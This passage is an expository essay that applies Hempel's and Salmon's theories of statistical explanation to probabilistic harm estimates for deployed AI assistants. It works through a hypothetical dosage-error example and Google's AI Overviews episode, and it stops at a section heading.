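# What counts as explaining a probabilistic risk estimate for a deployed AI system

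## Three questions one can ask about a stated risk

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a specified harm will occur over a specified use and period. Reliability engineers, epidemiologists and insurers have long worked with such estimates, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now give them for systems that people use millions of times a day. A developer may state the probability of a harm in advance, or someone may say after a harm has occurred that it was to be expected at this scale. Whether either statement explains anything depends on what the number means, how it was estimated, and what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have disputed since the 1940s.

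In May 2024, people on social media shared absurd examples of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results. One answered the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Google's post *AI Overviews* explained that practically nobody had asked this before and hardly any serious web pages covered it, but a geological software provider had republished a satirical piece that did. The post also reported that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared, and that in its tests overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature. It added that with billions of queries a day, "there are bound to be some oddities and errors".

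People use risk figures to approve releases, compare systems and account for accidents. A regulator deciding whether to approve a release needs a reason to believe the figure. A buyer choosing between two products needs figures that cover the same failures over the same kind of use. Someone injured by a bad answer wants to know what went wrong in that case, and may find the figure irrelevant.

### A risk estimate stated in full

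Take an invented assistant, open to the public, that answers 1,000,000 queries a day. The harm in question is an answer that recommends a dose of medicine large enough to injure an adult seriously. Let the harm rate, the probability that a single query ends in that harm, be one in a million. The deployment risk is a separate number: the probability that the harm occurs at least once over the whole stated use and period. If every query carries the same probability and the queries are independent of one another, the deployment risk for one day is

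1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The assistant gives an average of one dangerous answer per day, but it gives none on about 37 days in 100 and two or more on about 26. The chance that it gives none over thirty days is roughly one in ten trillion. The daily average is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one dangerous answer in a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a study of how often language models produce harmful outputs, has the same figures in a footnote. It correctly concludes that such a system would produce one harmful output a day on average, but it also treats the formula above as approximately equal to 1. The probability is close to the average only when the average is far below one.

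The full estimate is that the current version of the assistant, with its current filters, has about a 63 per cent chance of recommending at least one seriously harmful dose in a day when it answers 1,000,000 queries from the general public.

Someone who says only that "the risk is low" has not specified the harm, the amount of use, the users, or the version of the model. The harm might be the dangerous answer itself or an actual poisoning, which is rarer because many users will not act on what they read. The use might be one query, for which a one-in-a-million risk is low, or a month of traffic, in which a dangerous answer is practically certain at that rate. "The public" might or might not include people who try to trick the assistant. The estimate may also be for a version of the model that the developer replaced last week.

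In a textbook chapter on epidemiology, Rothman (2002) defines the average risk of a disease as the number of people who develop it during a period divided by the number in the population. He says that measuring risk in one person is usually pointless, because that person either gets the disease or does not. In *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, Ahlbom (2020) describes relating cases to a source population observed over a period as the core of the discipline, but says that mismatches between numerator and denominator still occur repeatedly. The numerator of Google's figure is the number of policy violations the company found, and the denominator is the number of unique queries, so a question typed by a thousand people presumably counts once. Readers cannot work out from this figure how often an overview is wrong without violating policy, or how many people saw a harmful one.

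### The event, the rate and the grounds for belief

Suppose the assistant tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The *event question* is why this particular harm occurred. An answer might be that the assistant had retrieved a web page with a misplaced decimal point, and that a filter failed to recognise the drug under its brand name. The *rate question* is why this harm occurs as often as it does, for example why dangerous doses turn up once in a million queries rather than once in a thousand or once in a billion. The misplaced decimal point on one page matters little to the rate, which depends on how the developer trained the model, how much of the traffic concerns medicines and what share of bad answers the filter stops.

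The justification question is why anyone should believe the stated probability. People can ask it before any harm has occurred. An answer would include test results, records of use and the sampling method. The developer might present these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The difference between the event question and the rate question has a close parallel in medicine. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) separated the determinants of individual cases from the determinants of the incidence rate, which is how often a disease arises in a population. He warned that where everyone has the same exposure to a necessary agent, studies that compare the sick with the healthy will miss the agent and find only markers of susceptibility. Similarly, if all the assistant's queries pass through the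 same faulty filter, an investigator who compares the harmful exchanges with the harmless ones will notice unusual drug names but miss the filter, because the harmless queries went through it too. To find the filter, the investigator has to compare the assistant with another system, or compare its behavior before and after an update.

A request for grounds differs from a request for an explanation in a more basic way, because only the request for an explanation normally presupposes that the statement is true. The philosopher Carl Hempel drew this distinction in his influential 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Someone who asks why the television apparatus on the Moon probe Ranger VI failed accepts that it failed and wants an explanation. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks "why should this be so?" wants grounds for believing it. Hempel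 called questions of this second kind reason-seeking or epistemic.

The event question therefore assumes that the assistant recommended the dose, and the rate question assumes that the rate is about one in a million. The justification question does not assume that the figure is correct. A developer who explains why its harm rate is so low before anyone has established that it is low is answering the rate question prematurely.

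Hempel used examples from the sciences to show that good grounds for believing a claim may not explain why it is true. Measurements can give excellent reason to believe that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day and over longer periods, that metals resist electric current more as they warm, or that some chemical inhibits the growth of cancer cells, without explaining why. Likewise, a developer might draw 100 million answers at random from its logs, have reliable reviewers check them, and find 100 dangerous doses. This would be strong evidence for a rate near one in a million, but it wouldn't show what causes the dangerous doses.

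Conversely, Hempel argued that any adequate explanation of an event must also contain information that would give good grounds for believing that the event occurred. This claim rests on his view that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, and his critics rejected it. Even if he was right, the grounds concern only the event explained. The story of the decimal point and the brand name may give reason to believe that Tuesday's answer occurred, but it would fit a harm rate a thousand times higher just as well. An account of the rate doesn't identify which weakness let Tuesday's answer through, and theories of statistical explanation disagree about whether it still explains that answer.

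The everyday use of "explain" blurs these distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that people speak of explaining the meaning of a word, how to bake a pie, and why they made a decision, where to explain is to justify. Philosophical theories of scientific explanation cover only why things happen, whether a single event or a repeatable pattern. So when a company offers to "explain its risk figure", it is worth asking which kind of explanation it means. In Google's post, the remarks about satire and the lack of serious pages address the event question for the rocks answer. The figure of one in 7 million is a rate, and Google did not say in the post how it had searched for violations.

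### Explanandum, explanans and statistical law

Philosophers call the statement of what is to be explained the *explanandum*, and the statements offered to explain it the *explanans*. The explanandum has to be specified exactly. In Hempel's example, a request to explain the aurora borealis has a clear meaning only once one says which fact about it needs explaining, such as that it normally appears in high northern latitudes or that its light shows the spectral lines of certain gases. "The dosage incident" is just as indefinite. The explanandum could be that the model composed the dangerous sentence, that the filter let it pass, or that the user believed it, and each would need a different explanans. A statement can also be true and well supported without being an explanans. For example, a field guide can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about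 the species.

One ingredient of many explanations is a *statistical law*, a general statement that cases of one kind have a certain probability of being of another kind. Hempel wrote the simplest form as

p(G, F) = r,

which means, roughly, that in the long run a proportion r of the cases of F are also cases of G. A slightly irregular die may show an ace with probability 0.15. An atom of the radioactive gas radon has a probability of one half of disintegrating within any period of 3.82 days. For the assistant, F is a query under the stated conditions, G is a seriously injurious recommendation, and r is 0.000001.

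A law of this form covers queries that nobody has typed yet and implies something about what would happen if people typed them, whereas the count of 30 dangerous answers to last month's 30 million queries describes only those queries. Hempel illustrated this with a regular four-sided solid. One can sensibly say that it has a probability of 1/4 of landing on a given face even if someone destroys it before the first throw, because the statement attributes a disposition to the object. It is less obvious that an assistant has a disposition as settled as that of a solid or an atom, because its developer updates it every few weeks and its users keep changing.

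### What the probability can mean

The formula can express different claims, since people disagree about what a probability is. On the frequency view, it is a proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the simplest version, in which the probability of an attribute is the proportion of actual cases that have it within a finite group, called the reference class. If 1,000 of the assistant's first billion answers recommend an injurious dose, the harm rate over those answers is one in a million. This definition makes probabilities easy to check, but it has some odd results. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and an assistant that has not yet answered anything has no harm rate. Other frequentists use the proportion in an infinite series of trials. One of them, Richard von Mises, accepted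 that "probability of death" then has no meaning for a single person. By the same reasoning, the probability that one particular query ends in harm would have no meaning.

On the propensity view, a probability is a physical tendency. Charles Sanders Peirce said that a die has a "would-be", which he compared to a person's habit. Karl Popper attributed the tendency to the whole setup for throwing the die. His version fits the assistant better, because the assistant's harm rate depends on the filters and the users as well as the model. Some propensity theorists mean a tendency to produce certain frequencies over a long series of trials. Others mean a tendency to produce a result on a single occasion, so they can talk about the probability that Tuesday's query would go wrong. Donald Gillies, who defends the long-run version, objects that nobody can test such single-case claims.

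A probability can also be a degree of belief, traditionally measured by a betting price. An engineer who believes to degree 0.63 that the assistant will recommend at least one injurious dose tomorrow would regard 63 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. Subjectivists in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and change by a fixed rule when new evidence comes in. Two engineers can meet both requirements and still give very different figures. Other philosophers add requirements, such as David Lewis's Principal Principle. In simplified form, a rational person who knows the objective chance of an outcome, and has no further information about how it turns out, must believe in the outcome to exactly that degree.

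What would justify a stated risk depends on which of these readings is meant. A count of past answers can settle a claim about an actual frequency, but it is only evidence about a tendency, because a misleading run of results is always possible. If the probability is a person's degree of belief, a listener will want to know what evidence the person had and how often their earlier probabilities have matched the facts. Hempel insisted on a related distinction between statistical probability, an empirical relation between kinds of events, and inductive probability, the support that evidence lends to a statement. "One query in a million ends in harm" uses the statistical notion. "Our tests make it 95 per cent probable that the rate is below one in a million" uses both, since the 95 per cent is inductive and the rate is statistical.

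### Randomness and ignorance

A developer who knew that the harm rate was exactly one in a million still could not tell which of tomorrow's queries would go wrong, or whether any would. This is *aleatory* uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes it as variability that remains under perfect knowledge and that more data cannot remove, though more data can improve the estimate of a probability distribution. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of information, which better data or better models can in principle reduce. Suppose the assistant's test results are compatible with any harm rate from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Further testing will narrow that range but will not make the next answer more predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about the error bar on an estimated rate of random events,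 which shrinks as observations accumulate even though each event stays as random as before.

Some of the assistant's randomness comes from its software. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random, so the same query can receive a safe answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a specified behaviour its elicitation probability. When the study on tail risks sampled answers to the same queries repeatedly, significantly more of the queries yielded at least one harmful output. The rest of the randomness comes from the users, who decide what to ask. A harm rate of one in a million averages over both sources, so it could describe an assistant with the same tiny risk on every query, or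 one that fails every time on one query in a million and is safe on all the others.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between randomness and ignorance is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. Its example is a coin toss, which most people treat as random. Someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the uncertainty would then count as ignorance. Similarly, the assistant's random draws come from a program that starts from a number called a seed, so an engineer who had kept the seed and every other detail of the computation could in principle replay Tuesday's answer exactly. For an analyst whose model of the situation contains only the query and the settings, that answer was random.

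*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also criticizes machine-learning researchers for using the distinction in different ways. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the more radical view that a probability always expresses a rational degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. A developer who accepts this view still has two separate jobs, estimating the risk and reducing it. More testing may show that the assistant's harm rate is lower than the developer feared, but dangerous answers will become rarer only if someone changes the model, the filters or how the assistant is used.

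## Hempel's view: to explain a harm is to show that it was to be expected

Google's remark that billions of queries a day are bound to produce some errors resembles an explanation in Hempel's sense. He held that an explanation of an event is an argument from general laws and particular conditions to the conclusion that the event occurred, and that it succeeds if those premises show that the event was to be expected. He applied this test to every explanation of an event, though he allowed premises that made the event reasonably probable rather than certain.

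The test is useful in practice because it requires a general claim that engineers can check. If an investigator blames Tuesday's tenfold overdose on a misplaced decimal point on a web page, a listener can fairly ask how the two are connected. The investigator has to add a general claim, such as that the assistant copies doses from the pages it retrieves and that its filter checks only the generic names of drugs. An engineer can test that claim by giving the assistant other pages with wrong doses and other brand names. Hempel's 1962 paper *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* compares a causal claim with no definite laws or conditions to a note that reports a hidden treasure but not its location. The claim becomes more useful as investigators specify the laws and conditions more precisely.

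If an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, someone who knew the premises before the event could have used the same argument to predict it. Hempel therefore held that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether people already know of the event when they construct the argument. He defended half of this claim, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. He left open whether every good prediction is a potential explanation, since a long record of past coin tosses may support a forecast of later tosses without explaining them.

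The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people sometimes learn a premise of an explanation only from the event it explains. In his example, metal fatigue explains why a bridge collapsed, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough. Hempel replied that anyone who had known this beforehand could have predicted the collapse, and that not knowing it is a practical and perhaps temporary limitation. He called such explanations *self-evidencing*. They are not circular, because an explanation does not have to prove that its event occurred. Many reviews of software incidents are presumably self-evidencing, since engineers often discover a gap in a filter when something gets through it. Their explanation is weak while the incident is the only evidence of the gap, but they can usually test the filter again.

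### Deduction from strict laws

Hempel's basic model is the *deductive-nomological* one, from the Greek word for law. In the 1962 paper, Hempel explained why a metal lid that is stuck on a glass jar comes off after a short time in warm water. The premises are laws about how heat passes between bodies and how much metal and glass expand, together with conditions such as the materials and the tight fit at room temperature. The conclusion follows with logical certainty:

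L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)  
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)  
————————  
E (the event to be explained)

The deduction must depend on at least one of the laws, and the explanation is true only if all its premises are true. This deductive model would fit the assistant if the software always copied the first dose it found and the filter never stopped an unfamiliar brand name. Such strict laws rarely hold for a program that draws its words at random, so explanations of its behavior usually need statistical laws.

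### From the harm rate to the deployment risk

A *deductive-statistical* explanation deduces a narrower statistical regularity from more general statistical laws. Hempel's example concerns gamblers who expect tails after a run of heads. Because a fair coin gives heads with probability 1/2 and its tosses are independent, the probability of heads after any run of heads is still 1/2. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of theories of explanation, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon gives an older example that uses the same mathematics as the assistant's case. In the seventeenth century, the Chevalier de Méré asked why a player who throws two dice 24 times has less than an even chance of getting at least one double six. The probability of a double six on one throw is 1/36, so the probability of missing it on all 24 throws is (35/36)^24, or about 0.51, which leaves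 about 0.49 for at least one double six.

The assistant's deployment risk follows in the same way. If p is the harm rate and the n queries are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one dangerous answer rises from 63.2 per cent for a day to 99.9 per cent for a week of 7,000,000 queries. The deduction explains why almost every week contains a dangerous answer even though almost every answer is safe.

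A developer who says that some harm was to be expected is relying on the average rate of failures and on a premise about whether they occur independently or in clusters. Suppose the dangerous answers come in bursts of 100, because a misprinted page supplies 100 answers before anyone corrects it. The assistant still gives an average of seven dangerous answers a week, but a burst occurs only about once every fourteen weeks, so the chance of any dangerous answer in a given week is about 7 per cent.

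The deduction does not answer the rate question, that is, why p has the value it does. Salmon points out that the laws of probability have no factual content, which means that all the empirical content in de Méré's case is in the premises about the dice. For the assistant, the empirical premises are the value of p and the independence of the queries, so answering the rate question with the formula only repeats the first premise.

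A different deductive-statistical explanation could explain the rate. In his other example, Salmon derives the half-life of uranium-238, about 4.5 billion years, from the laws of quantum mechanics and facts about the nucleus. A developer might similarly show that one query in 100 concerns a dose, that the model drafts a harmful answer to one in 1,000 of those, and that the filter misses one in ten of these drafts. Multiplied together, these figures give the rate of one in a million. Each figure still needs its own explanation, but the developer has at least identified where the rate comes from.

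Hempel's model is not much help in judging such attempts, because it doesn't distinguish derivations that explain from those that don't. A law can be deduced from the conjunction of itself and any other law, but this explains nothing. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim admitted in a footnote to their 1948 article that they could not exclude such cases. According to Salmon, Hempel's 1965 essay doesn't solve the problem either, and the problem is just as serious for statistical laws.

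### From a statistical law to a single event

To explain a single event by a statistical law, Hempel proposed the *inductive-statistical* model. In his main example, John Jones recovers from a severe streptococcal infection after treatment with penicillin. Penicillin does not always cure such infections, but it does so with high probability. Let S stand for having the infection, P for receiving large doses of penicillin, R for recovery, and j for Jones's illness:

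p(R, S·P) is close to 1  
Sj · Pj  
════════ [makes practically certain]  
Rj

The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without implying it. Hempel put "practically certain" beside the line because the phrase describes a relation between premises and conclusion. Jones either recovers or does not, and his recovery is likely or unlikely only relative to given evidence. Where the law has a definite probability r, the premises give the conclusion the same probability. If someone draws a white ball from an urn with 999 white balls and one black one, the argument explains this result by giving it a probability of 0.999.

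The number r must be fairly close to 1, though Hempel thought it would be arbitrary to name a minimum such as 0.8. Some critics thought no argument can explain an outcome if its premises leave another outcome possible. Hempel answered that this requirement would exclude much of accepted science. Ten milligrams of radon will almost certainly shrink to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in two half-lives (7.64 days), because the sample contains more than 10^19 atoms that decay independently. It would be odd to deny that the half-life explains this result merely because another result is possible.

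Hempel's model also fits the assistant's week. The law is that a week of 7,000,000 queries under the stated conditions has a 0.999 probability of containing at least one dangerous answer, and last week was such a week. Given these premises, at least one dangerous answer was to be expected. If Hempel is right, anyone who accepts the premises can explain why the week was not free of harm.

### Which harm was to be expected

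The user who received the overdose on Tuesday wants to know about that particular answer. The same harm rate gives very different probabilities to statements that people easily confuse.

| Statement to explain | Probability | Explained on Hempel's 1965 model? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous answer during the week | 99.9 per cent | Yes |
| At least one dangerous answer on Tuesday | 63.2 per cent | Doubtful, because the probability is not close to 1 |
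| A dangerous answer to this particular query | 0.0001 per cent | No |
| A safe answer to this particular query | 99.9999 per cent | Yes, if the answer had been safe |

The harm rate implies a 0.999999 probability of a safe answer to this query, so by Hempel's test a safe answer was to be expected. The risk estimate therefore does not give an inductive-statistical explanation of this particular harm.

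Each answer was expected to be safe, even though the week was expected to contain a harm. Hempel called this feature of his model *nonconjunctiveness*. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences. Each of the 1,023 sequences that did not occur had a 1023/1024 probability of not occurring, so the model explains each absence separately. But all these absences together mean that the one remaining sequence occurred, and that had a probability of only 1/1024. Similarly, each of the week's 7,000,000 answers was almost certain to be safe, but the chance that all of them would be safe was less than one in a thousand.

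Hempel also called an explanation *partial* if it accounts only for something weaker than the statement people want explained. For example, Sigmund Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" on a sheet of notes in September. He attributed the slip to a wish that a patient who was due on that date were already there. Even if people's slips always express their wishes, this implies only that Freud's slip would express the wish in some form, not that he would write this date on this sheet. "Some harm was to be expected at this scale" is likewise at best a partial explanation of Tuesday's answer, and a weak one, because a dangerous answer to any of seven million queries would have fitted it equally well.

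The statement also becomes easier to support as the period gets longer or the product gets worse. A spokesperson can raise Tuesday's 63 per cent to 99.9 per cent by talking about the whole week. If the harm rate were ten times higher, a week without harm would be practically impossible, and the explanation of "at least one harm" would be even stronger. The number of harms is more informative. Hempel pointed out that the probability of heads can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, although it cannot explain why a particular toss gave heads. Similarly, at a harm rate of one in a million, the probability of between 15 and 45 dangerous answers over thirty days is above 99 per cent. The rate could explain a total in that range, but not a total of 300.

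### True premises and contrary outcomes

Hempel found a more serious difficulty in his own model. Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin, and patients with such a strain probably will not recover when treated with it. Suppose Jones has a resistant strain and receives penicillin. We can argue from the high recovery rate among treated patients in general that he is practically certain to recover, and from the low rate among treated patients with resistant strains that he is practically certain not to. Both arguments have true premises. Deductive explanations cannot conflict in this way, because true premises never imply contradictory conclusions. Salmon traces the difference to the logical rule that adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, although it can reverse a strong inductive argument.

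Tuesday's query raises the same problem. The system answers 99.9999 per cent of all queries without the harm. But suppose that a few queries both retrieve a misprinted page and name a drug by a brand that the filter does not know, and that 95 per cent of these receive an answer with a dangerous dose. If Tuesday's query is one of these few, a dangerous answer was practically ruled out relative to all queries, but to be expected relative to the smaller group.

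Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, distinguished two forms of this *ambiguity*. It is ontic when both sets of premises are true, whether or not anyone knows it, and epistemic when people at a given time accept both sets. Hempel agreed that the event to be explained must have actually happened, which means only one of the two conclusions can qualify, but he thought this did not solve the main problem. If the event had turned out the other way, the same body of knowledge would have explained that outcome just as readily. A developer who can explain a safe answer and a dangerous one in this way has not shown that either was to be expected.

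### The requirement of maximal specificity

Hempel's remedy was the *requirement of maximal specificity*. Take an argument from p(G, F) = r and Fi to the conclusion Gi, with r close to 1, and let K be the set of all statements that people accept at the time, including both premises. The argument explains Gi relative to K only if it meets this condition:

If, according to K, i belongs to a subclass F₁ of F, then K also contains a statistical law p(G, F₁) = r₁, where r₁ = r unless that law is a theorem of probability theory.

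If people know that the case belongs to a narrower group, the explanation requires them to know also that the probability of G in that group is the same. The "unless" clause is needed because people who ask for an explanation normally know already that i is G. They can therefore place i in the class of Fs that are also G, where the probability of G is trivially 1. Without the clause, that class would disqualify every explanation that gives G a lower probability.

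Hempel illustrated the condition with malaria. Suppose 90 per cent of people infected with the parasite fall ill, but 95 per cent of infected people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene stay well. If Jones is infected, has the gene and stays well, the gene explains why. If he had fallen ill, the 90 per cent figure could not have explained it, because he belongs to a narrower group in which only 5 per cent fall ill. By the same reasoning, engineers who know about the misprinted page and the brand name can explain Tuesday's answer with a probability of 0.95, provided they know of no narrower group with a different or unknown rate. Their explanation uses the rate for cases with that page and brand name, not the harm rate of one in a million.

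In 1965, Hempel argued that two rival explanations could not both meet the condition. Suppose one gives G the probability r₁ because the case is F, and the other gives not-G the probability r₂ because the case is H. K then places the case among the things that are both F and H. If both arguments pass, G has the probability r₁ in that narrower class and not-G has the probability r₂, so the two must add up to 1. This is impossible because each is close to 1. Richard Grandy later showed that the condition did not exclude every conflict, and Hempel replaced it in 1968 with a more complex version. In *Hempel's Ambiguity*, Coffa (1974) objected that Hempel's proof for this version fails too, because it assumes without justification that something exists.

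The radon explanation easily meets the requirement. According to physical theory, temperature, pressure and chemical surroundings don't affect radon's rate of decay, so an experimenter who knows these details can ignore them. No comparable theory covers the assistant. Its developer may know that last week was the first after an update and included a public holiday. Read strictly, the requirement disqualifies the 99.9 per cent explanation unless the developer also knows that such weeks have the same probability of harm. It is also hard to decide which groups matter for a deployed system. If the update had raised the harm rate, some harm that week would have been even more probable, but the explanation would still fail because 99.9 per cent would be the wrong figure for weeks like that one.

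The requirement does not determine how strongly anyone should believe that the event occurred. Hempel at first treated it as a rough substitute for the rule that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, but in 1968 he withdrew this and treated the two separately. Engineers who have read Tuesday's answer in the log can be practically certain that it was dangerous, but the probability in their explanation of it is still 0.95. A report that gives only one of these figures should make clear which it is.

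### Coffa's objection and Hempel's retreat

On Hempel's account, whether an inductive-statistical argument explains an event depends on what people know. Suppose Tuesday's query had received a safe answer by luck. A press officer who knew only the general harm rate could explain the safe answer by that rate. An engineer who knew about the misprinted page and the brand name could not, because safe answers are rare for queries involving both. Neither is mistaken on this account, since each judges the explanation relative to a different body of knowledge K.

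A deductive explanation with true premises is a true explanation whether or not anyone knows it. Hempel had no corresponding notion of a true inductive-statistical explanation. Coffa argued that we can understand what a well-confirmed chair would be because we first understand what a chair is. Similarly, a well-confirmed deductive explanation is an argument that we have good reason to regard as a true explanation. But if nothing counts as a true inductive-statistical explanation, we cannot have reason to believe that a given argument is one. Coffa concluded that Hempel's account was not a theory of explanation at all.

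Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, agreed that the point was crucial. He imagined Laplace's demon, a being that knows all the laws and conditions and can deduce everything that happens. It would have no use for inductive-statistical explanations, which suggests that they only stand in for deductions that people cannot carry out. Hempel did not want this result. He regarded statistical explanation as a distinct kind of explanation, and noted that physicists had come to accept some statistical laws as basic laws of nature. If so, some statistical explanations should be correct regardless of what anyone knows, but his theory does not allow for them. A company can still say that a harm was to be expected given what it knew, but on Hempel's theory this does not mean it has found the true explanation.

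Hempel also withdrew the requirement of high probability, in a postscript written in 1976, after critics objected that a high probability can rest on irrelevant facts and that improbable events can have good explanations. Without the requirement, the rate of one in a million is no longer too low to explain Tuesday's answer. But such an explanation could not show that the answer was to be expected, because at that rate it was not. The same law would also apply to the 999,999 safe answers in an average million, so a defender needs something other than a high probability to distinguish an explanation from a statement of the odds.

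## Salmon and Jeffrey: relevance instead of high probability

Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey objected to Hempel's requirement of high probability. Salmon collected arguments that show an event to be highly probable, or even certain, without explaining it. Jeffrey argued that people who know how a chance process works understand its improbable results as well as its probable ones. Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite facts that change the event's probability, whether the resulting probability is high or low.

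### Events that would have happened anyway

Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) sums up Hempel's account of single-event explanation in four conditions. The premises must make the conclusion certain or highly probable, be true, include a general law that the argument needs, and leave out no available evidence that would change the probability.

Suppose John Jones takes vitamin C and recovers from his cold within a week. Almost all colds treated with vitamin C clear up within a week, so his recovery was to be expected. This argument has the same form as Hempel's penicillin example and meets all four conditions. But almost all colds clear up within a week whatever people take, and Salmon understood from controlled tests that vitamin C made no difference to the proportion.

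In Salmon's psychotherapy example, a patient's neurotic symptoms ease after psychoanalysis, as they do for a substantial percentage of patients. If that percentage is high, explaining the improvement by the treatment also meets the conditions. However, many people with such symptoms improve without therapy. Salmon did not know whether patients in analysis did better, and he held that the explanation has no value until someone finds out by comparing them with an untreated control group.

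Henry Kyburg showed that deductive explanations have the same weakness. His example explains why a sample of table salt dissolves in water by citing a dissolving spell cast on it and the generalization that all salt under such a spell dissolves. Salmon's example explains why a man does not become pregnant by citing his regular use of his wife's birth control pills and the generalization that no man who takes them becomes pregnant. Both conclusions follow with certainty, so no further evidence could weaken them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of Hempel who denied that "all hexed salt dissolves" is a law would need a principled reason, because the generalization has no exceptions and seems to meet Hempel's criteria.

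Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity doesn't exclude these cases either, since the recovery rate is the same in every narrower group of people who take vitamin C. Salmon noted that a small amendment would exclude them. The explanation would have to use the widest group that meets the requirement, which here is everyone with a cold. He thought a more basic problem would remain, because Hempel's account would still require a high probability.

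Salmon also retells a joke about a man who moans at the corner of Broadway and Forty-second Street to keep wild tigers away. When a passer-by objects that there are no tigers around, the man takes this as proof that he is doing a good job.

A developer can make the same mistake about a safety measure. Suppose the assistant has a filter against abusive language, and 99.99 per cent of conversations with the filter on are free of abuse. The developer can cite the filter and this percentage to explain why a particular conversation was free of abuse, and this answer meets all of Hempel's conditions. But if 99.99 per cent are also free of abuse with the filter off, the filter explains nothing. If only 99.9 per cent are free of abuse without it, the filter reduces abusive conversations from ten in 10,000 to one. The 99.99 per cent figure is the same in both cases, so the developer also needs a figure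 for comparable conversations without the filter.

Salmon compared the mistake to a confusion the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found in theories of evidence. Carnap distinguished how firm a belief is from how much firmer new evidence makes it. The belief that the next conversation will be harmless is very firm at 99.99 per cent, but learning that the filter is on makes it no firmer if the rate is the same without the filter. A medical test, by contrast, might raise the probability of a rare disease from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a large increase that still leaves the disease unlikely. Hempel required an explanation to make the event firmly expected, whereas Salmon looked for the difference that the cited facts make. Reviewers of a safety claim need the same distinction when they ask how much a test result adds to the support for it.

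### Paresis and other improbable events

Scriven had already described a case in which an explanation seems good although the event was improbable. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated through its earlier stages. Salmon estimates that about 25 per cent of these people develop it. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not get paresis. But if the patient does get it, the doctor will explain it by the untreated syphilis.

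Hempel replied that such cases are not yet explained. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so knowing that a patient had the infection would not lead us to expect paresis. An explanation would have to add whatever distinguishes the patients who develop it from those who don't. The reply has some force, because a necessary condition often explains nothing. Every juvenile delinquent was born, but this does not explain the delinquency. Salmon answered that being born does not distinguish delinquent boys from other boys, whereas people with untreated syphilis are much more likely to develop paresis than people in general.

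Salmon accepted that medical researchers might find further factors, but he denied that the explanation depends on their doing so. He imagined an alloy of radioactive uranium-238 and lead-206 in which a single atom decays during a certain minute. The explanation is that it was a uranium atom, while the lead atoms are stable. Yet any given uranium-238 atom is extremely unlikely to decay in a given minute, and according to physics, nothing beforehand distinguishes the one that will decay from the others. If Hempel was right, nobody could ever explain this decay, however much physicists learned.

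Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, argued that improbable results in general can be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin whose tosses are truly random and come up heads 90 per cent of the time. Hempel's model explains heads but not tails. But the bias and the toss are the only facts that influence either result, so it would be arbitrary to say that someone who knows them understands one result and not the other. Salmon agreed, and credited Jeffrey with a lucid statement of the point. In Salmon's words, improbable events are explained as "highly improbable occurrences which happen, nevertheless, with a certain definite frequency".

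Some philosophers continued to defend the high-probability requirement on the ground that the more probable an event is, the closer it comes to being necessary. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, objects that this requires a measure of partial necessity, and that any choice among the infinitely many possible measures would be arbitrary. He prefers the analysis of Peter Railton, who noticed that Hempel had combined two aims, showing that an event falls under a law and showing that it was to be expected. A radioactive decay can fall under an exact statistical law and still be very improbable, and Railton thought the law was what mattered for explanation.

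Another possible defence of high probability is that an improbable event becomes highly probable over enough independent trials, as in Google's remark about billions of queries. Salmon accepted this as an explanation of why such events happen occasionally, but not of why one happened on a particular occasion. In his example, an alpha particle inside a uranium nucleus hits the surrounding energy barrier about 10^21 times a second, with a chance of about one in 10^38 of escaping each time. If we wait long enough, it will almost certainly escape, but we can explain why it escaped on a particular hit only by saying that every hit has that tiny chance.

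Salmon regarded this answer as an explanation because physics allows no further distinction among the hits. The assistant's developer could give an answer of the same form by saying that one query in a million goes wrong and Tuesday's happened to be the one. But that answer would be as good as Salmon's only if nothing distinguished Tuesday's query from the rest, and this query was distinguished by the misprinted page and the unfamiliar brand name.

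### The statistical-relevance model

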